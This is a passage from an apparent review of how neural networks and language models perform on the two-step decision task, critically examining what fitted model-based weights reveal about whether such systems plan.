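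Repeating the test would weaken it, because after enough reversals a mouse could learn the four stored responses described above and switch without looking ahead. Only the first few reversals would be informative, so each animal would provide very little data. Outcome devaluation has the same limitation, which the two-step task was designed to overcome.

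## Neural networks and language models on the two-step task

Researchers know exactly how a neural network was trained and can stop it from learning at any time, neither of which is true of a mouse. In the best-known case, a group at Google DeepMind trained a network purely by model-free reinforcement learning, and its choices still showed the planning signature.

### A model-free algorithm that trains a second learner

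In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) used a recurrent network, which carries its activity over from one step to the next and can therefore retain information about recent events. At each step of the two-step task, the network received its previous action and reward, the time step and the current state, and produced a probability for each possible action. A model-free algorithm then adjusted the network's connection weights so that actions followed by more reward than expected became more likely.

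The network trained on many short episodes, each with a new task from the same family. For the two-step task, the network had 48 units and each episode lasted ten trials. The researchers reset the network's activity before each episode. After training, they froze the weights, so the network could store what it learned during a test episode only in its activity.

A simpler experiment showed that a frozen network can learn in this way. The network chose between two slot machines whose chances of paying out changed with each episode. After 20,000 training episodes, the frozen network lost less reward than two standard learning algorithms, but more than the optimal strategy. It performed at chance when its inputs did not include the reward.

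In 2018, the group proposed that the prefrontal cortex works in a similar way, with slow learning in the synapses producing a network that can learn quickly through its activity. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) lists model-based behaviour in the two-step task among the findings the group's model explained. The review also describes later evidence from a reversal-learning task, in which learning across sessions depended on synaptic changes in the orbitofrontal cortex and learning within a session depended on the region's activity.

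The reduced task helps explain how model-free training can produce the planning signature. Suppose one state is good throughout each episode, and the experimenter picks it at random. The network first chooses A, reaches *b* by a rare transition and gets a reward. There is then an 80% chance that *b* is the good state, so choosing B will be rewarded with probability 0.61 and choosing A with probability 0.39. The network goes through this sequence in thousands of training episodes. B brings more reward on average, so the algorithm makes B more likely after that sequence, without using the transition probabilities. Once the weights are frozen, the network still switches to B, as a planner would.

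The network can't store a separate response for every sequence of events. Each trial can unfold in eight ways (two actions, two states, two outcomes), so nine trials have 8⁹, or about 134 million, possible sequences. The network has to summarise them, and in this task it needs only one number, the count of outcomes that point to *b* minus the count that point to *a*. A network that tracks this difference is using the latent-state strategy, although nobody programmed it to.

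The network could instead have learned to plan, and with fixed transitions it would have made the same choices. As with trained animals, only a change in the transitions could reveal whether the network was planning, and only if it had not practised such changes during training.

*Been There, Done That* (2018) gave a similar network a memory for individual episodes. Second-stage states came with barcodes that could cue recall of an earlier episode. The network could then repeat its action from that episode if the action had been rewarded, which the researchers called episodic model-free control. Or it could choose the action that usually leads to the state where it had found the reward, which they called episodic model-based control. The network learned the model-based version and combined it with the two ordinary strategies. The same ambiguity remains, because a network could also produce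 this behavior by attaching a stored response to the remembered state and outcome.

Some later networks do look ahead. The 2023 review describes one that uses a learned model of its environment to imagine experience and updates its next choice accordingly. This resembles Dyna, except that the imagined experience changes the network's activity rather than its weights.

### GPT-3 and CogBench

A language model that plays the two-step task through a text prompt also has fixed weights, so it can learn only from the record of earlier trials in the prompt. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) tested the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, on several psychological experiments. After each trial, a program added the model's choice and the result to the prompt. GPT-3 played 20 rounds of the two-step task in each simulation, and Binz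 and Schulz interpreted its choices as model-based.

However, GPT-3 failed a separate test of causal reasoning, and its answers to other problems sometimes depended on irrelevant details. In a logic puzzle, it picked the correct two of four cards, but it picked a wrong pair when Binz and Schulz listed the cards in a different order. Whether it shows a planning signature in the two-step task might similarly depend on how the task is worded.

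In *CogBench*, Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues (2024) gave the task to 35 language models. By default, they ran 100 simulations per model, each with 20 trials. They measured "model-basedness" as the regression coefficient on the interaction of reward and transition, scaled so that a random agent scores 0 and the average person scores 1. GPT-4 scored well above 1. Models with more parameters had higher scores (p < 0.001), but the amount of training data and the use of code in training made no significant difference.

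CogBench did not fit any rival strategies, and its scoring cannot distinguish planning from the reward-as-cue strategy. Coda-Forno and colleagues write that choices suggest model-based control if they reflect the previous trial's second-stage state and reward, but the reward-as-cue strategy uses the same two facts.

The wording of the prompt makes such a rule especially easy to apply. The prompt describes a search for treasure in space and lists the spaceship, planet, alien and result for each earlier trip. The two choices are the spaceship "to planet X" and the spaceship "to planet Y". The volunteers in 2011 had to learn where each picture usually led, but here each option's name includes its usual destination. A language model could therefore produce a perfect planning signature by naming the last planet it visited if it found treasure there, and the other planet if it didn't.

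Akam and colleagues doubted that people use extended-state strategies in the original task, partly because a few hundred trials are too few to learn them. This doubt does not apply to language models, which may have learned from their training text the general pattern of returning to a place that gave a reward, and could apply it from the second trial. GPT-4 may have used a more sophisticated strategy, but the score does not show that it did.

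Scores above the human average are also hard to interpret, because a model can outscore people by choosing less randomly, without planning any better. Coda-Forno and colleagues set the temperature to 0, which makes a language model give its most likely answer every time, even when another answer is almost as likely. The planner in the first worked example had a planning index of about 0.5, but it would score 2 if it always took the better action.

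Coda-Forno and colleagues also suggest that a model's success in the task may indicate how model-based it is, because the proprietary models that could solve the task scored high on both measures. But they acknowledge that planners and model-free learners earn the same average reward in their design, so planning can't explain why some models earned more. More capable models may make more sensible choices at both stages.

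Coda-Forno and colleagues tested two additions to the prompt on GPT-4, PaLM 2, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Step-back prompting asks a model to identify the key concepts and principles before reasoning towards an answer, while chain-of-thought prompting asks it to work through the problem in smaller steps. On a weighted average, step-back prompting raised model-basedness by 118.59% and chain-of-thought prompting by 64.59%.

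This is evidence that writing out some reasoning changes how language models choose. The reasoning may have helped them work out where the spaceships lead, or find a simple rule and follow it consistently. The written steps might show which of these happened, but the score is based only on the choices.

### Llama 3 without rare transitions

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, compared several learners in a simpler version of the task. Going left always led to an "Apple" state and going right to an "Orange" state. A second choice between left and right then led to a fixed reward. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, played 100 runs of 30 episodes. The researchers chose its actions at random in the first seven episodes of each run so that it saw enough of the task. The 70B model earned significantly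 more reward than chance and often found the best route. The 8-billion-parameter version did little better than guessing.

They fitted three models to the choices of the larger version. The negative log-likelihood measures how badly each one predicts, so lower is better.

| Fitted model | What drives the first choice | Negative log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Learned values that include later rewards | 2729 |
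| Short-sighted Q-learning | Immediate rewards only | 2864 |
| Repetition | How often the model chose each action before | 5745 |

When Q-learning, a model-free algorithm, goes left, it moves the stored value of that action towards the value of the better option in the Apple state. The short-sighted learner ignores later rewards, and the first move never earns a reward by itself, so this learner develops almost no preference between left and right. Its worse fit shows that Llama's first choices took later rewards into account, as a planner's choices also would.

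Demircan and colleagues did not fit a planner, and the task had no rare transitions or second pair of starting options that could have separated planning from model-free learning. A Q-learner would have differed from a planner only by a short delay in updating the value of the first choice. Suppose all values start at 0, the learning rate is 0.5 and an option in the Apple state gives a reward of 1. Both learners raise the value of that option to 0.5. The planner then immediately values going left at 0.5, while the Q-learner keeps it at 0 until the next visit.

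The Q-learner's advantage was also modest. If the fit covers only the 23 episodes per run in which Llama chose for itself, a coin flip would score about 3,188 on the 4,600 choices. Q-learning would then give Llama's choices a typical probability of 0.55. The repetition model did far worse than a coin flip, which suggests that the fit could not reduce its tendency to repeat to zero. Its poor score therefore rules out only a rigid form of repetition.

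The researchers also recorded Llama's internal activity in versions of the task where the transitions or the rewards changed halfway through. Comparing its choices just after each kind of change would test planning better than the three-way fit does.

All these models are several generations old, and training methods have changed since, so their play is weak evidence of how current models would play. Coda-Forno and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback behaved more like people across their tests. By contrast, a large 2026 study by Binz and others found that post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, makes models less human-like.

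### Centaur, a language model trained on human choices

More recent work on the two-step task has mostly tested how well language models predict people's choices. In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of more than 10 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychological experiments. They left the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the total, to predict each person's next choice.

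Centaur can also play through an experiment itself if a program feeds its choices back into the prompt. In simulations of the two-step task, some runs looked purely model-free, some purely model-based and others mixed, as people's choices do. This is a harder test than predicting one choice at a time, because errors can accumulate. But the researchers had trained Centaur to imitate people, and they used the same measure of how model-based choices were for both Centaur and people. If some people seem model-based because they use a latent-state strategy, or seem mixed because they misunderstand the task, a model that imitates them well will seem model-based or mixed too.

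Binz and colleagues then tested Centaur on the magic carpet version of the task. Psych-101 includes two-step experiments with spaceships but none with carpets. Centaur's average negative log-likelihood was 0.51 per choice, compared with 0.61 for the hybrid model and 0.63 for Llama without the additional training. A coin flip would score 0.693. On a typical trial, the three models therefore assigned probabilities of about 0.60, 0.54 and 0.53 to the choice the person made.

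Centaur's advantage over the hybrid model may come partly from adapting to individual differences that a hybrid model fitted to each person would also capture. The hybrid model in this comparison used the same parameters for everyone, taken from a spaceship experiment, so it could not adjust to people who planned more or less than average. Centaur could adapt to each person because its prompt included their earlier choices.

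### The LAPITHS critique

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) argue that Centaur's success is neither unique nor evidence of human-like thinking. They used five general-purpose language models without special training on human choices. For each decision, a search program gave the models the relevant part of a file about the task's reward structure. The models predicted 300 human decisions from 150 trials.

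| Predictor | Negative log-likelihood per choice |
|---|---|
| Centaur | 0.51 |
| Llama 4 Maverick with the file | 0.54 |
| GPT-4o with the file | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.1 with the file | 0.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the file | 0.56 |
| DeepSeek-R1 with the file | 0.58 |
| Hybrid model | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.63 |
| GPT-5.1, without current-trial rewards in the file | 0.688 |
| Coin flip | 0.693 |

The five models came close to Centaur, and the difference between Centaur and Llama 4 Maverick was not significant (p = 0.095). But the file had included information about rewards on the current trial, which people do not have when they choose. When Da Pelo and colleagues removed it in a control experiment, Llama 4 Maverick's score rose to 0.669 and GPT-5.1's to 0.688, both close to the score for guessing. They acknowledge that the good fit depended heavily on this information. The original result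 therefore doesn't show that an ordinary language model can match Centaur from a description of the task alone.

The scores were also measured in different ways. Binz and colleagues read the probability of each choice directly from Centaur. Da Pelo and colleagues could not do this for all their models, so they asked for each prediction 150 times and counted how often the answer matched the person's choice. They used a temperature of 0, at which a model should always give the same answer. The answers still varied because of small irregularities in how the hosting system runs the model, so the counts need not match the model's own probabilities. Da Pelo and colleagues advise caution in comparing the scores and describe their significance tests as approximate.

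Their main argument does not depend on these scores. They call it an "ascription fallacy" to infer from human-like behaviour that a system works as people do, because many different mechanisms can produce the same choices. Centaur's developers trained it to reproduce human choices, so a good match shows that the training succeeded, but not how Centaur arrives at its predictions. The two-step task strongly supports this argument, since much simpler learners than Centaur can produce the planning signature without planning.

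Da Pelo and colleagues also score how closely Centaur's mechanism resembles human cognition. They give it 0.17 out of 1 for structure because it meets only one of their four requirements, which is to keep earlier events available while it chooses. It has no human-like memory limit, its weights do not change during the task, and they see no explicit calculation that combines transition probabilities with state values.

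The low score mostly reflects the criteria the researchers chose, and two of these judgements are open to question. Fixed weights do not rule out trial-by-trial learning, because the network of Wang and colleagues also had frozen weights during testing, yet it learned from each reward through changes in its activity. The judgement that Centaur does not calculate with transition probabilities is based on its general architecture, not on an examination of its internal activity during the task.

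Da Pelo and colleagues also challenge Centaur's match with brain activity. Binz and colleagues used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people doing the two-step task, with correlations of up to about 0.37. Da Pelo and colleagues instead asked language models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision. The results correlated with the human pattern at 0.86 to 0.93, but the models' instructions included an example of such a pattern. A model could get a high correlation by copying the general profile, in which some regions are always more active than others. Da Pelo and colleagues recognise that their numbers are not comparable with Centaur's, but the results do show that a high correlation across regions is easy to obtain.

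### Smaller models and what they use

*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) provides better evidence that Centaur's accuracy is not special. Oh and Gobet fine-tuned 14 language models on Psych-101. Models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, depending on how many additional weights were trained, were enough to match their reproduction of the 70-billion-parameter Centaur on people who were not in the training data. Larger models kept a clear advantage only on new experiments.

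Oh and Gobet then removed parts of the prompts in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When they also replaced the details of what people saw and what resulted from their choices with vague placeholders, the models' accuracy fell below chance. The models were therefore using the content of the trials, not just continuing a pattern of key presses. In the two-step task, that content includes the last state and the last outcome, so a model could pass this test by either planning or following a reward-as-cue rule.

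Oh and Gobet propose using such models to estimate how much of people's behaviour is predictable, rather than as theories of cognition. The estimate can reveal where an explicit theory falls short. By that standard, the gap between Centaur and the hybrid model on the magic carpet task suggests that people's choices contain regularities that the hybrid misses, at least when it has the same parameters for everyone.

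## What a fitted weight says about a language model's algorithm

A language model that predicts people's choices well may make its own choices in a different way. Suppose researchers let one play the two-step task, fit the hybrid model to its choices and obtain a weight w of 0.9. To conclude that the language model plans, they would have to argue roughly as follows:

1. The choices show the planning signature.
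2. The hybrid fits them best with a high w.
3. No rival strategy fits them as well.
4. So before each choice, the language model predicts where the actions lead and weighs the values of those states.

### What the signature and the weight establish

The signature and the high weight are largely the same evidence, because only the planner in the hybrid uses the transitions. A rule that involves no prediction can therefore raise w. In the reduced task, a learner that follows the four reward-as-cue rules without error never chooses against the preference of a planner whose learning rate is 1, which values each state by the latest outcome there. The latest outcomes in the two states differ on 68% of trials, and the planner then prefers the action that the rules give. On the other trials it is indifferent. A learner that repeats an action after a reward and changes it after a failure violates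 the rules after every rare transition, which is one trial in five. The hybrid therefore needs its planner to match the rule-following learner's choices. If both parts of the hybrid learn at a rate of 1, w has to exceed 0.625 for the planner to prevail every time the two disagree.

The fit is still informative. In the reduced task, where the reward probabilities swap in blocks, an interaction that remains after adding the correct-choice predictor is strong evidence against plain model-free learning, since none of the plain model-free learners that Akam and colleagues simulated there showed a positive one. When the probabilities drifted instead, this predictor removed only part of the false interaction, so researchers need one that also reflects how much the two states differ. A model fitted to some sessions may also predict the language model's choices in others, whatever algorithm produces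 them.

### Rules that need only the prompt

A person who follows the reward-as-cue rules has to remember how the last trial ended, but in a text version of the task, the last state and its outcome appear a few lines above the question. The prompt also includes the earlier trials, so a language model can compare the outcomes in the two states without keeping a running belief.

A language model also may not have to discover such a rule. Its training text may include descriptions of reversal-learning tasks. Researchers have also published papers and data on the two-step task since 2011. Some of these explain how a planner should respond to a rewarded rare transition, and a model that recognises the task could reproduce that response. New names and a new cover story make recognition less likely but can't rule it out.

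If the prompt states the transitions, the language model can work out the four rules once and then apply them. Naming each option after its usual destination, as the CogBench prompt did, makes this easier.

Suppose a prompt leaves out the transitions and gives the options neutral names, and on the first trial the language model chooses A, reaches *b* and receives a reward. A planner with no other information should choose A again, because A has only led to *b*. If the language model consistently switches to B instead, its assumption that A usually leads to *a* must come from somewhere other than the history.

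### Hidden states in pretrained models

The latent-state strategy requires more than a rule, because the learner has to combine evidence from many trials. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) examines whether agents that earn reward also represent the hidden state of their task. The tasks are finite automata, systems that move between a small number of states as symbols arrive. In one task, the symbols form a binary number and the state is its remainder after division by five. The agent sees every symbol but chooses only some of them, and the rest are random. It gets a reward only if the automaton finishes in an accepting state. Allchin trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the current state from the network's internal activity.

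Most of the study concerns small networks trained from scratch, but a preliminary part uses Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. The prompt did not explain the automaton's rule, and the language models wrote no reasoning. Before any training on the task, the probe decoded the remainder from the 3-billion-parameter model with 0.61 accuracy in episodes of eight symbols, compared with 0.20 for guessing. In episodes of 24 symbols, its accuracy was only 0.09 above guessing. Fine-tuning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to predict the state did not remove this decline. At 24 symbols, the largest model did about as well as the smallest on the counters with three or more states.

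A pretrained language model can therefore carry part of a hidden state over a short history, which makes latent-state inference a realistic alternative to planning. The hidden state of the reduced task may be easier to track than these remainders, because old outcomes in the two-step task stop mattering once the reward probabilities swap, whereas every symbol affects the remainder permanently.

Allchin also calculated how much reward an agent can earn if it remembers only the last few symbols. In a version that uses remainders after division by seven, an agent can earn 71% of the best possible reward by remembering one symbol and 96% by remembering four. The reward-as-cue rules also do well in the reduced task, winning on about 60.4% of trials, or 93% of what the best planner wins. A language model's success is therefore weak evidence of planning, although a win rate reliably above 60.4%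 would exclude the four rules on their own.

Being able to read the hidden state from a network's activity doesn't show that the network uses it to choose. When Allchin trained the 3-billion-parameter model on the seven-state task, the reward in several runs rose and then collapsed below the level of random play. In one of the collapsed models, the probe still read the state with an accuracy of 0.78, compared with at most 0.20 for guessing.

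### More trials and missing candidates

Language models remove one practical obstacle to comparing strategies, the shortage of trials. Akam and colleagues used 100,000 trials per simulated learner to tell their learners apart, while a person usually plays about 200. A language model can play far more than a person, but the histories need to differ, because at a temperature of 0 it should respond to the same history in the same way each time. If researchers can read the probabilities the model gives to A and B, they also learn more from each trial than they would from a single choice. They can also present the same history twice with only the last outcome changed, which avoids the problem of unequal starting values.

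But more trials can't reveal a strategy that was left out of the comparison. Suppose a planner gives each observed choice a typical probability of 0.60 and the best rival gives it 0.59. After 200 choices, the odds favour the planner by about 29 to 1. After 100,000, the natural logarithm of the odds has grown from 3.4 to about 1,680. These odds compare only the two candidates, so they could be just as lopsided if a third strategy had made every choice.

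In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang and Rajan (2025) found such a third strategy in a small transformer, the type of network that underlies most language models. They trained it on navigation tasks in grids and branching mazes. In each new environment, it received a record of exploratory moves and had to choose good actions without changing its weights. In the grids, it performed almost perfectly once the record contained a single reward. When the record contained only a roundabout route, it took a shortcut in more than 60% of tests, compared with 2% for random choices.

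When Fang and Rajan analysed the network, they found that it stored intermediate results with its memories of the record and retrieved them when it had to choose. This is neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning, although many researchers would take the behaviour as a sign of planning. Comparing a planner with a model-free learner would have favoured one of them, even though neither matched the network's algorithm.

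Automated searches by Kwon and colleagues and by Sun and colleagues show that the list of candidates is still growing for human choices too. No number of trials with fixed transitions can distinguish the latent-state learner from the inferring planner, which uses the same belief.

### Planners with a low weight

A low w is also inconclusive, because a language model may misread the prompt and still plan. Kwon and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both fitted hybrids that calculate the planner's values from the task's true transition probabilities. A language model that planned on every trial but confused the two destinations would show the planning signature in reverse. A hybrid whose w must lie between 0 and 1 could not represent this reversal.

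A prompt without the transitions can cause a subtler error. Akam and colleagues simulated a planner that keeps revising its estimates of the transitions, and found that rapid revision weakens the planning signature and strengthens the effect of reward. To see why, suppose a planner in the reduced task currently has the right probabilities, values both states at 0.5 and corrects its transition estimates by 80% of the error after each trial. It chooses A, reaches *b* by a rare transition and gets a reward, which raises V(b) to 0.75. Its estimate of the probability that A leads to *b* jumps from 0.2 to 0.84, so

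Q(A) = 0.84·0.75 + 0.16·0.5 = 0.71
Q(B) = 0.8·0.75 + 0.2·0.5 = 0.70

With β = 5, this planner repeats A with probability 0.51, whereas a planner that kept the right probabilities would do so with probability 0.32. Doing the same calculation for the other three kinds of trial gives this planner a reward index of 0.47 and a planning index of 0.42. These values would usually be interpreted as showing that it is about half model-free.

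Language models may also favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates this position bias in four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Asking the models to explain their reasoning before choosing increased the bias in three, from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1, and reversed it in the fourth. In a two-step prompt that always lists A first, such a bias would look like a lasting preference for A. The standard hybrid model has no parameter for this bias, so it could distort w. Researchers can randomise the order of the options and add a position term to the fitted model.

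### Four observations and five strategies

Some strategies that ordinary trials don't distinguish respond differently to news. In the table, every learner plays the reduced task, has learned that *a* is the good state, and has just chosen A and received a reward in *a*. An announcement then says either that the reward probabilities have swapped, so *b* is now the good state, or that the transitions have reversed, so A now usually leads to *b*. The entries assume that news directly changes a quantity only if the learner stores that quantity.

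| Strategy | One-trial signature | Influence of older trials | First choice after announced new rewards | First choice after announced reversed transitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model-free (λ = 1) | Absent after correction for starting values | Older rewards favour repetition after either transition | A | A |
| Reward-as-cue | Present | None | A | A |
| Latent-state | Present | Fades gradually, with the signs of the signature | B | A |
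| Successor representation | Present | Fades gradually, with the signs of the signature | B | A, unless the news changes its table |
| Planner | Present | Fades gradually, with the signs of the signature | B | B |

The first two columns follow from what each learner carries from one trial to the next. The plain model-free learner carries only its action values, and the reward-as-cue learner carries only how the last trial ended. The other three carry a belief or a value for each state.

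News about rewards changes that belief or those values at once. If *a* is now worth 0.2 and *b* 0.8, the planner and the successor learner calculate

Q(A) = 0.8·0.2 + 0.2·0.8 = 0.32
Q(B) = 0.2·0.2 + 0.8·0.8 = 0.68

and choose B. The latent-state learner now believes that *b* is good, and its stored response to that belief is also B. The plain model-free learner stores no state values that the news could change, and the last trial still tells the reward-as-cue learner to choose A.

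When both agents are told that the transitions have reversed, *a* is still the good state. The planner puts the new probabilities into its formula, gets 0.32 for A and 0.68 for B, and switches to B. The latent-state learner still infers that *a* is good, so it keeps choosing A.

The successor learner normally updates its table only through experience. With a learning rate of 0.1, it needs on average about seven experiences of each action before it prefers B. But in a task this short, the table's entry for A and *b* is the same probability that the announcement gives, so the learner could replace the entry with the announced value. A longer task would distinguish the learner from the planner more clearly, because news about a later link would not change the table's long-run predictions, as in the maze simulations of Russek and colleagues.

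The announcement can itself change a language model's strategy. After following the reward-as-cue rules for 200 trials, a language model may read that the transitions have reversed and work out the consequences for the first time. A correct switch shows that it can plan when the prompt draws attention to the transitions, but not that it planned on the earlier trials. Announcing a change in rewards has the same problem, since even a language model that follows a simple rule is likely to notice a sentence saying that the other planet now has the treasure. A failure to switch is evidence against planning only if the language model understood the message. Researchers can check this by asking about the transitions in a separate copy of the conversation.

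Forced trials like those suggested for mice, with only one first choice available, give less of a hint, because the language model sees the new destinations in the history without being told that anything has changed. An irrelevant announcement, such as that someone has repainted the spaceships, would test whether any interruption makes the model switch. But nobody can be sure that a reversal is new to a language model in the way that a first reversal is new to a mouse, because training may already have given the model the equivalent of the four stored responses that would solve the mouse task.

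### Written reasoning before the choice

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they choose, which gives researchers evidence that animals can't provide. The text might include a comparison of where the two spaceships usually fly, or only a note that the last planet had treasure and a plan to go back there. These suggest different hypotheses about the strategy, and researchers might not have thought of either from the choices alone. The text can also show that the model misread the prompt.

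But the written steps may not have produced the choice, and a fit to final choices can't show whether they did. The likelihood depends only on the probability that a strategy assigns to each choice after a given history. If one system calculates the action values in writing and another calculates the same values internally, every model will fit their choices equally well.

Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) show in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* what a fitted process model can add. In each game, one of four buttons turned red with probability 0.9 and the other three with probability 0.5. The player tried buttons for 2 to 15 rounds and then had to name the biased one. The game separates sampling (choosing which button to try) from inference (using the evidence at the end).

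The researchers tested eight language models with low and high reasoning effort. Extended reasoning reduced losses from poor inference by an average of 10.9 percentage points, but losses from poor sampling by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models matched or exceeded people at inference, but all of them still sampled less well than people.

In the fitted process model, one parameter measures whether a player overweights early or late evidence, and another measures how consistently the final choice follows the evidence. Extended reasoning usually made the language models weight early and late evidence more equally and follow the evidence more consistently, which moved their estimates towards the human ones. Guiomar and colleagues note that such explanations "remain behavioral". The fit describes how the choices changed but does not show that the language models carried out the fitted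 calculation, in writing or otherwise.

They therefore examined the internal activity of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. In one example game, the evidence shifted from favouring button C to favouring button A around the eleventh round. With high effort, the model's internal activity moved from the pattern typical of choosing C to the pattern typical of choosing A, while with low effort it stayed near the pattern for C. Both results agree with the fitted models, so they provide better evidence than the choices alone. The evidence is still correlational, and the round-by-round comparison covers only one game.

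A fitted w therefore describes a language model under a particular prompt and reasoning setting. Reasoning may also strengthen the planning signature just by making choices more consistent. For the planner in the first worked example, doubling β from 5 to 10 raises the planning index from 0.49 to 0.92, even though it plans the same way. A change of this size is realistic, because in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* Qwen 3's estimated consistency roughly doubled, from 0.31 to 0.61, when it reasoned first.

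Researchers can test the role of a model's written reasoning by erasing it and asking for the choice again. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves when erasing the reasoning must reduce accuracy. A single pass through a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't solve some problems that require a long series of dependent steps. On such problems, a model whose reasoning has been erased can do no better than a fixed number of passes allows, however it was trained. On two sets of mathematics problems, for which the theoretical limit is unknown, erasing the reasoning lowered the accuracy of open models by 0.52 to 0.82.

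Choosing in the two-step task does not obviously require such a series. The value of each state is a weighted average of past outcomes there. However long the history is, the planner's preference in the reduced task is 0.6 times the difference between two of these averages, which a language model could plausibly calculate in one pass. The model might write out a careful plan that does not affect its choice, or plan without writing anything.

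If removing the text does not change the choice, the text was not necessary for it. If the choice does change, the cause is less certain. As He and colleagues point out, a drop in performance may come from the missing reasoning or from how the model processes the altered text. A more specific test would change one statement to "A usually leads to *b*" and leave the rest intact. If the choice then reverses, the model was using that statement.

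A model's internal activity could show whether it has made a prediction before it writes any text. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) trained a decoder to recover an agent's next ten moves in a navigation task from its internal activity, recorded just before it began to reason and again just before its first move. In the two-step task, a similar decoder could look for the usual destination of each action. Researchers would then have to alter that representation and see whether the model's choice changes, since a network may contain information that it does not use.

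### Three wordings for three kinds of fit

How strong a conclusion a fit supports depends on which rival strategies were compared and whether the transitions ever changed. Even the last wording in the table does not establish whether the language model, when it chooses, works through the possible outcomes or looks up a stored result.

| Evidence | Strongest wording |
|---|---|
| A high w, with only plain model-free learners as rivals | With this prompt, the language model's choices resemble a planner's more than a plain model-free learner's. |
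| The planner also predicts new choices better than the reward-as-cue and latent-state strategies do | Of the strategies compared, planning predicts the language model's choices best, but a strategy that makes the same choices could have produced them. |
| The same fit, and correct first choices after forced trials with reversed transitions, under several cover stories | In this task, the language model uses information about where its actions currently lead when it chooses. |
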